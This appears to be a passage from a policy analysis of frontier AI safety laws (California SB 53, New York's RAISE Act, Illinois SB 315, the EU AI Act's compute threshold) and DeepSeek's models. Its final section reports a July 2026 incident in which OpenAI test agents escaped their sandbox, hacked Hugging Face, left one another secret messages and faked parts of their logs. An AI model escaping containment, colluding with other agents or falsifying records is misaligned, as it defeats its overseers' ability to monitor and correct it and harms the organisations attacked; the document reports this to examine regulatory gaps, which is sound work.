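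Most safety duties fall on large developers. Suppose a company with revenues of $400 million trains the largest model in the world. Before releasing it, the company must publish its web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The company must also report serious incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to publish any assessment of that risk.

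A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, the protections it applies, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful oversight, or a model that evades control. The law sets no numerical limit on how likely such an incident may be before a company has to hold its model back.

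The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This makes a published promise enforceable, which is an improvement over a blog post, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that commits to 30 days of testing and stops after 25 has broken the law, while a rival that commits to three days and completes them has not. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty per violation is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue condition.

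Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures somebody, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It covers unauthorised access to model weights only if somebody is killed or injured as a result, even though the main reason for protecting the weights is to prevent later misuse.

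SB 53 closes the nerve-agent gap in SB 1047, because it excludes only information that is available from a source other than a general AI model. But its criteria for updating the compute threshold are less closely tied to danger. SB 1047 directed the state agency to consider how much compute had gone into models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier", and to consider how early, simply and verifiably a company can tell whether the law applies to it. Those are sensible aims for a trigger, and they are close to the administrative reasons that Heim and Koessler give for using compute, but they omit the reason that concerns safety.

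SB 53 fits Critch's prediction that a law usually passes if its demands look achievable. According to the legislature's findings, the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published frameworks. The law mainly requires the rest to do the same, and all of them to follow the frameworks they publish.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

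MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original RAISE Act required a safety and security protocol, which the attorney general could read in full. The rewritten Act, as printed in a January bill (New York State Senate, 2026), instead follows California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million and the same definition of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical to California's, though under New York's wording companies must describe their approach "in detail". The Act is now more specific about which documents a company must publish, but no more specific about how safe a model must be.

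A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system. It can require further reports and publications, which could make companies' frameworks easier to compare. But this power concerns information, so the office probably couldn't use it to set a limit on risk.

New York also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs. The statement contains names, addresses, major owners and contact details. Although the requirement resembles a licence, it mainly registers developers and gives no information about the safety of their models.

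Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It uses the same trigger and revenue condition and imposes most of the same duties. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
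|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a main violation | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
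| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis of a de facto national standard and calls the approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The standard would be for disclosure. A company operating in all three states can satisfy most of their requirements with one framework, which is a good reason to support the laws.

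Federal law could still displace these state laws. Days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation, as the law firm Jones Walker notes. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, and by summer 2026 Congress had not passed a law to replace the state ones. At the Illinois signing, Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had so far been unwilling, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

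California and New York can let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois extends this to its whole Act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits at least as strict as those the Act requires. The White House accord of September 2026 includes an external auditor, but it would probably not qualify because it is voluntary.

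### What an auditor can check

The audit is the main new feature of the Illinois law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. That is accurate, but an auditor needs something to verify a company's conduct against.

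The Act requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section that contains the main duties. That section requires a large developer to publish a framework on the same ten subjects as in California, follow it, issue transparency reports and avoid materially misleading statements. The auditor therefore works from a statute that lists subjects and a framework that the developer wrote.

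The company in the earlier example sets its first dangerous tier for biological risk at a 25-point rise in untrained people's success rate. Its latest model produces a 20-point rise, and the company releases it without extra protections. The auditor can check that the company tested as many people as its framework promised, that it reported their scores honestly, and that the executive who approved the release had the authority to do so. If so, the company has complied. An auditor who finds 20 points alarming has no basis in the Act for failing the company. The recommendations the Act calls for cover how the company can comply better, not where it should set its threshold.

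SB 1047 used almost the same words, requiring an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this section". But that section also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An auditor in California, unlike one in Illinois, would therefore have had to ask whether a rise of 20 points made the risk unreasonable, or at least whether the company had taken reasonable care in deciding that it didn't. Some auditors would no doubt have avoided the question by describing the company's procedures at length.

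Financial audits work better because companies don't write their own accounting rules. If each company could define profit for itself, an auditor could confirm that it had applied its definition correctly, but investors couldn't compare companies. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which cover how to gather and weigh evidence but not how much biological risk is too much.

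Such an audit is still useful. ARI, an American advocacy group, claims in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises within two years. An auditor with access to unredacted documents would have a good chance of noticing if a company quietly worked around its framework, but would probably find that the company had complied if it openly weakened the framework and published its reasons. ARI also says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. That is true of these three state laws, but too sweeping if it includes the EU, where Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks.

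The audit's independence is also limited. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and it must hire one every year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has some reason to be lenient. SB 1047 would have had the state write binding rules for audits and fine auditors who broke them deliberately or recklessly. The Illinois legislation includes neither provision. It gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, but it lets the company restrict copying and note-taking and doesn't expressly entitle auditors to run tests on the model.

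A court could still consider whether a company's precautions were adequate, but only after a disaster. All three laws leave duties under other laws in place, so victims could sue for ordinary negligence. A framework with a lax threshold and an audit report that did not address it might then become evidence about whether the company had been careful.

### A trigger for companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, July 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. The trigger could instead be a developer's revenue or its annual spending on AI research. They developed the proposal before Ball joined the White House science office.

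The state laws already focus partly on companies rather than individual models. Compute determines who is a frontier developer, revenue determines which frontier developers have heavier duties, and the framework covers the whole company's approach to risk. Removing the compute condition would bring in a company with $2 billion in revenue and five models trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations each, which SB 53 does not currently cover at all. It would also end the arguments about whether to count synthetic data, distillation or models joined together. A company that learned to build equally capable models with a tenth of the compute would also remain under the law.

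Revenue, however, is a poor measure of what a young company can build. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no customers has no revenue. A threshold based on research spending would cover it. Such a threshold would also cover the $400 million company with the world's largest model if, for example, that model took 5 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $350 million at Heim and Koessler's price. But a law based on spending has to define AI research, and accountants at a carmaker and at a chatbot company would define it differently. Newsom's small, specialised model from a small company would not be covered by a revenue test or a spending test.

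Changing the trigger in this way would change who has to write a framework, but the company would still choose the limits in it. The change might help indirectly, because some rules about companies are easier to test than rules about models. An inspector can check whether a laboratory encrypts its model weights, or whether the person who approves a release earns a bonus from it, without first deciding how capable a model must be to be dangerous.

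## DeepSeek's models: high capability below the EU line

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that did about as well as leading American models on many standard tests. Training V3 took about a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which builds on V3 and reasons at length before it answers. The two models are a good test of compute as a proxy for danger because DeepSeek published enough detail for outsiders to calculate the compute.

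### V3 and R1 at release

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion on each token. In its technical report, DeepSeek (2024) gives the amount of pre-training data as 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula yields:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware figures are consistent with that estimate. Pre-training V3 took 2.66 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections for the Chinese market. At the Commission's peak speed for an H100, that amounts to 3.3 × 10^24 operations if utilisation was about 35%, which is well within the usual range. DeepSeek estimates that the whole training cost $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour. This excludes earlier research and experiments, so it is not what a newcomer would have to spend to build V3.

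The table shows some of DeepSeek's test results alongside compute estimates for V3's rivals from Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*. All scores are percentages.

| | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.5 | 88.6 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
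| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2 | 23.3 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 17.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and companies tend to report tests on which their models do well. But V3 would have to be much less capable than these results suggest for training compute to be a good guide to capability.

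The comparison with Llama 3.1 is the most reliable, because Meta published the model's parameter count and amount of training data. V3 roughly equalled Llama 3.1 on general knowledge and beat it on the other four tests with less than a tenth of the compute. OpenAI and Anthropic published no such figures, so Epoch AI inferred the compute for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely from their benchmark scores. That makes their comparison with V3 partly circular, since the method assumes that models with similar scores used similar compute. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. If OpenAI found the same efficiencies as DeepSeek, GPT-4o may have used much less compute than the table shows.

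R1 is a harder case for the proxy, because its gains came almost entirely after pre-training. DeepSeek (2025) first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked them against a known solution. The training method then gave each answer a score relative to the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

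Here r is the answer's own reward. If four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The method adjusts the parameters to make answers with positive scores more likely. This training gave R1-Zero no demonstrations of how to reason, but its answers grew longer during training and increasingly included checks of its work and attempts at other approaches. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

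R1 itself went through further stages of training that made its answers more readable and more useful outside mathematics and coding. According to the Brussels think tank Bruegel, it reached the top five of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, puts R1's reasoning on par with that of OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model when R1 came out. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but can't estimate the amount.

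If post-training made up 20% of R1's total, as Erben and colleagues reported, the total was about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's own settings suggest a smaller share. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, the answers would contain about 2.1 × 10^11 tokens in all. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six, which gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 2% of V3's pre-training. The computation needed to relate tokens to one another in such long answers, along with R1's later stages, could raise this to several per cent. On either estimate, R1's total was less than half the EU threshold.

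European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He also said the threshold should be adjusted over time.

Kimi K2, a model from another Chinese company, was also pre-trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to a comment on the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead*.

### V4 and what evaluators found

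DeepSeek's models of 2025 all kept V3's basic design. The first new one came with V4 in spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. V4 comes in two sizes, and anyone can download the weights of both. DeepSeek (2026) trained the larger, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion active parameters:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

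That is 3% below the EU threshold, and the formula is not accurate to within 3%. When Erben and colleagues accounted for details it omits, their estimate for Llama 3.1 rose by about 6%. The same correction would put V4-Pro at 1.03 × 10^25, just above the threshold, though the correction may be smaller for V4 because its design reduces the compute needed to process long texts. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true value, so DeepSeek could probably defend a figure on either side of the threshold.

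Post-training makes it even less certain whether V4-Pro is above the threshold, though how the compute is counted doesn't affect what the model can do. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate all of them. If the post-training that counts took more than about 3% as much compute as pre-training, V4-Pro is above the threshold under the Act's preamble. But the Commission doesn't count the training of a larger parent model, and it is debatable whether the same exclusion covers specialists that start from V4-Pro's own base model.

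DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best models by three to six months on reasoning. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre within NIST, tested V4-Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, some of them not public, which it had chosen before seeing any results. It concluded that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and performed similarly to GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old at the time.

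CAISI combines the results into a single score, and each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4-Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would therefore solve it about 93% of the time. The gap was wide in cybersecurity, where V4-Pro solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, against 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. It almost disappeared in graduate-level science, where V4-Pro scored 90%, Opus 4.6 91% and GPT-5.5 96%. CAISI's private tests are harder to train for than public ones, which is a good reason to prefer its estimate to DeepSeek's, but outsiders can't repeat those tests.

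This evaluation measured capability and cost but not safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes an earlier evaluation that did cover security. It found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in both performance and security, and that these shortcomings might pose risks to application developers, consumers and US national security. A count of training operations reflects at most the difference in performance, not the difference in security.

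### Three loose links

Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds because training compute is related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. DeepSeek's models show how loose each of these relationships is.

A scaling law for loss has roughly this form:

L = E + A × (k × C)^(−α)

L is the loss, C the training compute, and E the error that no amount of training can remove. Researchers fit A and α to experimental results. The multiplier k is the efficiency of the training method relative to a reference method, for which k equals 1. A developer can lower the loss by raising either C or k, but a compute threshold counts only C. If V3's method was 12 times as efficient as Llama 3.1's, its 3.3 × 10^24 operations were equivalent to about 4 × 10^25 operations with Llama 3.1's method.

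Part of that efficiency came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters on each token, while Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion. DeepSeek also credits training V3 to predict more than one token at a time. Better data can raise k too, for example when a developer removes duplicates so that the model doesn't use compute on the same text twice.

Loss, in turn, is an average over a lot of text, so it is a poor measure of any one ability. V3 answered fewer short factual questions correctly in English than GPT-4o, but scored higher on a Chinese version of the test (64.8% against 59.3%). DeepSeek attributes this to the larger share of Chinese text in V3's training data. The link between loss and ability is much weaker still for R1-Zero. It started from the same base model as V3, and its AIME score rose fivefold through a kind of training that doesn't aim to reduce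 prediction errors. A regulator could not have predicted that increase even from the base model's exact loss.

How much risk a model's capability creates depends mostly on things outside the training run. V4-Pro and GPT-5 are about equally capable on CAISI's measure, but OpenAI runs GPT-5 on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Anyone can download V4-Pro, train it to stop refusing dangerous requests and run it in private, and DeepSeek cannot take it back. Heim and Koessler also point out that a more capable model may be more accurate and harder to trick, which lowers the risk of accidents while the risk of misuse goes up. They say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

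### Getting more from the same training compute

Estimates of how much compute better methods save range from about 1.3-fold to 20-fold, partly because they measure different things. The lowest comes from comparing two DeepSeek models. V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, and its base model beat V3.2's on 17 of 24 tests. If V3.2 took at least as much compute as V3, the saving is at least 1.3-fold over some 16 months. Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 gives a saving of about 12-fold, but that estimate rests on only two models, one of which had a compute-intensive design. The highest figure is the top of the 5- to 20-fold range that Heim and Koessler cite for post-training techniques.

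To adjust the threshold for efficiency, a regulator would have to pick one of these factors. Dividing 10^25 by 1.3 gives 7.7 × 10^24, which would cover V4-Pro but not V3. Dividing by 12 gives 8.3 × 10^23, which would also cover V3, along with many models that nobody worries about.

Reinforcement learning has changed the relation between compute and capability most abruptly. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get useful gains from much more post-training. In Epoch AI's example, the new methods would cut the pre-training cost of reaching the same performance from $200 million to $20 million, with post-training still at $2 million. The tenfold saving in pre-training is rough and varies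 by benchmark.

Epoch AI uses this to explain why GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on many useful tasks, including coding, even though it probably took less compute to train. OpenAI had found that extra post-training brought better returns, but it lacked the time and the computing power for experiments to do this with a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it put as much post-training as it could into a smaller one. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' training compute, so estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while the forum comment on Kimi K2 implies five to nine times more.

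OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 is the better model. This matters less for a threshold than for a ranking, because a trigger at 10^25 FLOP applies equally to any two models above it. Epoch AI also expected the exception to be brief, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. It cited an estimate that developers could multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. At that pace, post-training would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to the same size in eight months, and further gains would again require much more total compute.

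Distillation transfers ability from one model to another with little compute. DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to write training examples for V3, although R1 was built from V3's base model. To measure the effect, DeepSeek fine-tuned an older model, V2.5, on similar examples. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its answers became about twice as long. All of V3's post-training took 5,000 of its 2.79 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. That figure covers only V3's own training, so it presumably leaves out the compute used for R1. DeepSeek also used R1 to train several much smaller models, which outperformed their standard versions, and released them to the public.

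Finally, a user can get a better answer by letting a finished model compute for longer. When R1-Zero answered each AIME question many times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, the score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. Sixteen answers of 10,000 tokens each would take about 1.2 × 10^16 operations, a few billionths of V3's pre-training. The smaller V4 model reasons about as well as the larger one when it computes for longer, though it has less factual knowledge and does worse on the hardest multi-step tasks. No count of training compute includes these operations, and a developer couldn't report them in advance because its customers decide how many to pay for.

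### Hooker's objection and the reply

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker predicted much of this and called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. She also pointed out that the law treats two models that use the same compute alike, even if only one of them has had safety training.

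Hooker's evidence was mostly about small models that beat large ones. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters, and in about two years the best score on a public leaderboard among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a large one trained on little. V3 is a better example than any Hooker had, because DeepSeek published both its parameter count and the amount of training data, and V3 matched Llama 3.1 with less than a tenth of the compute.

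She recommended that governments specify which operations count, say openly which future risks they are worried about, and stop relying on compute alone. A model's tier would depend on an index of several measures, with a threshold that moves automatically to a set percentile of the models released that year. An index that included test scores would have flagged V3 and R1, but somebody has to choose the weights, and nobody can test a model before it exists. A fixed percentile would also have regulators examine the same share of models, say the top 5%, whether every model that year was harmless or half of them could help build a weapon.

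In the same year, Heim and Koessler accepted that Hooker had found real difficulties but thought she had misjudged the purpose of thresholds. They argued that stricter duties should be triggered by better measures. Compute is a crude measure, but it can justify light, provisional duties such as notifying a regulator or running tests. Burdensome or final duties need a more precise measure, such as a capability test. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that pre-training might one day matter less, but expected any such change to be gradual, giving regulators time to adjust.

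Heim and Koessler have the better argument about the purpose of thresholds. A threshold can be useful even if it sometimes catches a harmless model, since making the developer fill in some forms does little harm. But this defence excuses false alarms much better than it excuses missed models. A compute threshold triggers no Article 55 duties, however light, for a model that falls below it. The Commission can still designate such a model, but the threshold will not have helped to identify it.

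Training methods seem to have improved fairly steadily. DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, already scored as well as a typical model with 4.6 times its compute, so V3 mostly drew attention to an existing trend. Reasoning models were a much sharper break. Heim and Koessler's figures ran to July 2024, the new post-training methods appeared around September, and R1 was available to download by January 2025, all within six months, which is less time than most legislatures need to amend a law.

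Their premise that post-training takes little compute was correct when they wrote it, and probably still held for R1. They were also right that leaving post-training out would change the total only slightly, but that is no longer a good reason to leave it out. R1-Zero improved greatly at mathematics through training that added little to the total, so a small share of the compute can produce a large change in the model. If post-training has since grown as Epoch AI expected, the premise no longer holds for the largest reasoning models. The AI Act's choice to count post-training now looks right, though counting it would not have brought V3 or R1 above the threshold.

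Compute still matters, although Hooker was right about the direction of change. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates used more than 10^25 FLOP, including Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3, which were among the most capable of their time. V4-Pro took three times as much compute as V3 and was still eight months behind on CAISI's measure. The EU's threshold probably covers most models that introduce a new capability, but it is much worse at covering the models that match them a few months later. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that any new capability will be widely available and unrestricted within a year.

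### Missing a model and judging one

A compute threshold can fail by missing a dangerous model. V3 and R1 show how easily that could happen, although nobody has shown that either model was dangerous. A better proxy would help. If the Commission replaced its count of operations with CAISI's capability score and set the trigger at 750, V4-Pro, which scored 800, would be in the category regardless of what anyone decided about its specialist models. Some cases would still be borderline, such as GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 749, plus or minus 46 points.

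The Commission would then have V4-Pro's test results and would need to decide whether the model was safe enough. The better proxy would not help it make that decision. CAISI reports that V4-Pro solved about a third of its hacking challenges, fewer than Opus 4.6 and the same share as GPT-5.4 mini, but it sets no score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. The earlier finding on security has the same limit, because comparing a model with its American rivals doesn't show whether it is secure enough.

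Unlike V3, Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold, so the proxy worked as intended. The model came under heavier duties, but this didn't settle whether Meta should have let anyone download it.

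## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: what the triggers gave regulators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. (An agent is a model that pursues a goal through a long series of its own actions.) OpenAI said no human had directed the attack. OpenAI published a technical report in August, as did METR and Redwood Research, two research groups it had allowed to investigate. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

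OpenAI is one of the companies that compute thresholds are meant to identify, so the attack shows what officials get from a threshold when it covers the right developer.

### Whether the models were above the thresholds

Stan reports that two models powered the agents, one of them OpenAI's flagship, Sol. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI had not released the other. The number of models is uncertain, because KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg report that there were three.

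OpenAI doesn't publish Sol's training compute, but it is very probably above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for the older GPT-4.5 was more than six times the threshold, and OpenAI has signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

The threshold of 10^26 in California's SB 53 is harder to judge. Epoch AI's estimate puts GPT-4.5 below it, while the forum comment on Kimi K2 puts GPT-4.5 well above it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

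Under California's law, a company becomes a frontier developer by training one frontier model, meaning a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which refers in places to a frontier model. If OpenAI trained the unreleased model with 5 × 10^25 operations, some of what that model did might not count as an incident, even though the law covered OpenAI because of a larger model.

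### A model that never leaves the company

The EU AI Act's duties generally begin when a provider puts a model on the market. The Act exempts earlier research, testing and development, but not tests in real-world conditions. Experts therefore doubt that it covers the attack, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relays a Euronews report. A Commission official disagrees, saying in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

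The official's reading lets the Commission ask about an escape but would do little to prevent one. Article 55 requires providers to find and reduce risks, which helps only if they do it before an attack. If the duty starts only when a model escapes, a company that took no precautions beforehand has not broken it.

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company only uses internally. She quotes OpenAI's statement in its technical report that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". She thinks the question is especially important if AI systems start building new versions of themselves, because much of that work would happen inside companies.

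The Act's preamble partly supports her. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A preamble only guides the interpretation of a law, so OpenAI could still contest this in court. Its case would be weaker for Sol if Sol was already on sale in the EU, because the research exemption covers only work done before a model reaches the market.

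California's law is clearer. A large developer must cover internal use in its framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the catastrophic risks from that use. According to National Law Review, the developer must send a summary every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. A California State Assembly analysis notes that a late amendment to the bill made these summaries confidential. The law took effect in January 2026, so on the usual schedule the office could have had two summaries from OpenAI by the time of the attack. They would be the only advance information the Californian trigger gave officials about models in internal use, and the public can't find out whether they mentioned the possibility of an escape.

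### What the Commission asked, and when

In May 2026, the Commission still depended on companies to offer it access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI had offered access to a new cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not made a similar offer after four or five meetings about its Mythos model. The Commission's spokesperson avoided saying whether it had asked for access to Mythos.

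After the July attack, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. It found the three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 evaluation runs. Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). It is unclear how voluntary these reports were. The Act's duties on providers, including the duty to report serious incidents, had applied for almost a year, but the Commission couldn't yet fine providers for breaching them.

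That changed on 2 August. The Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). Soares reports that the Commission's AI Office had 145 staff at the time, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 36 in the unit that evaluates models. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

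The first formal requests went out on 29 August, 27 days after the powers took effect. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports that the Commission confirmed sending requests to more than 30 companies. That figure overstates the scale of the safety inquiry. Mondaq says more than 30 companies received the questions about copyright and training data, because they had not published summaries of what they trained on. The Commission didn't say how many received the questions about safety.

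Henna Virkkunen of the Commission confirmed in an interview that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 9 October 2026). These first questions concerned compliance with the Act in general. The Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions on 6 November about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

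An incident report can only contain what the developer has noticed, so a stricter duty to report would not fully solve this problem. A duty to monitor agents during tests might do more, though its effect would still depend on how good the monitoring was. At the time of Virkkunen's remarks, the Commission was still analysing the answers to its first requests, and she said it could open investigations later.

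### What the law compelled in California

OpenAI did not have to report the attack to California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He meant the law's threshold for a critical safety incident, not its compute threshold. Part of the reason, according to the Assembly's analysis, is that late amendments narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, so a loss of control without deaths or injuries doesn't count.

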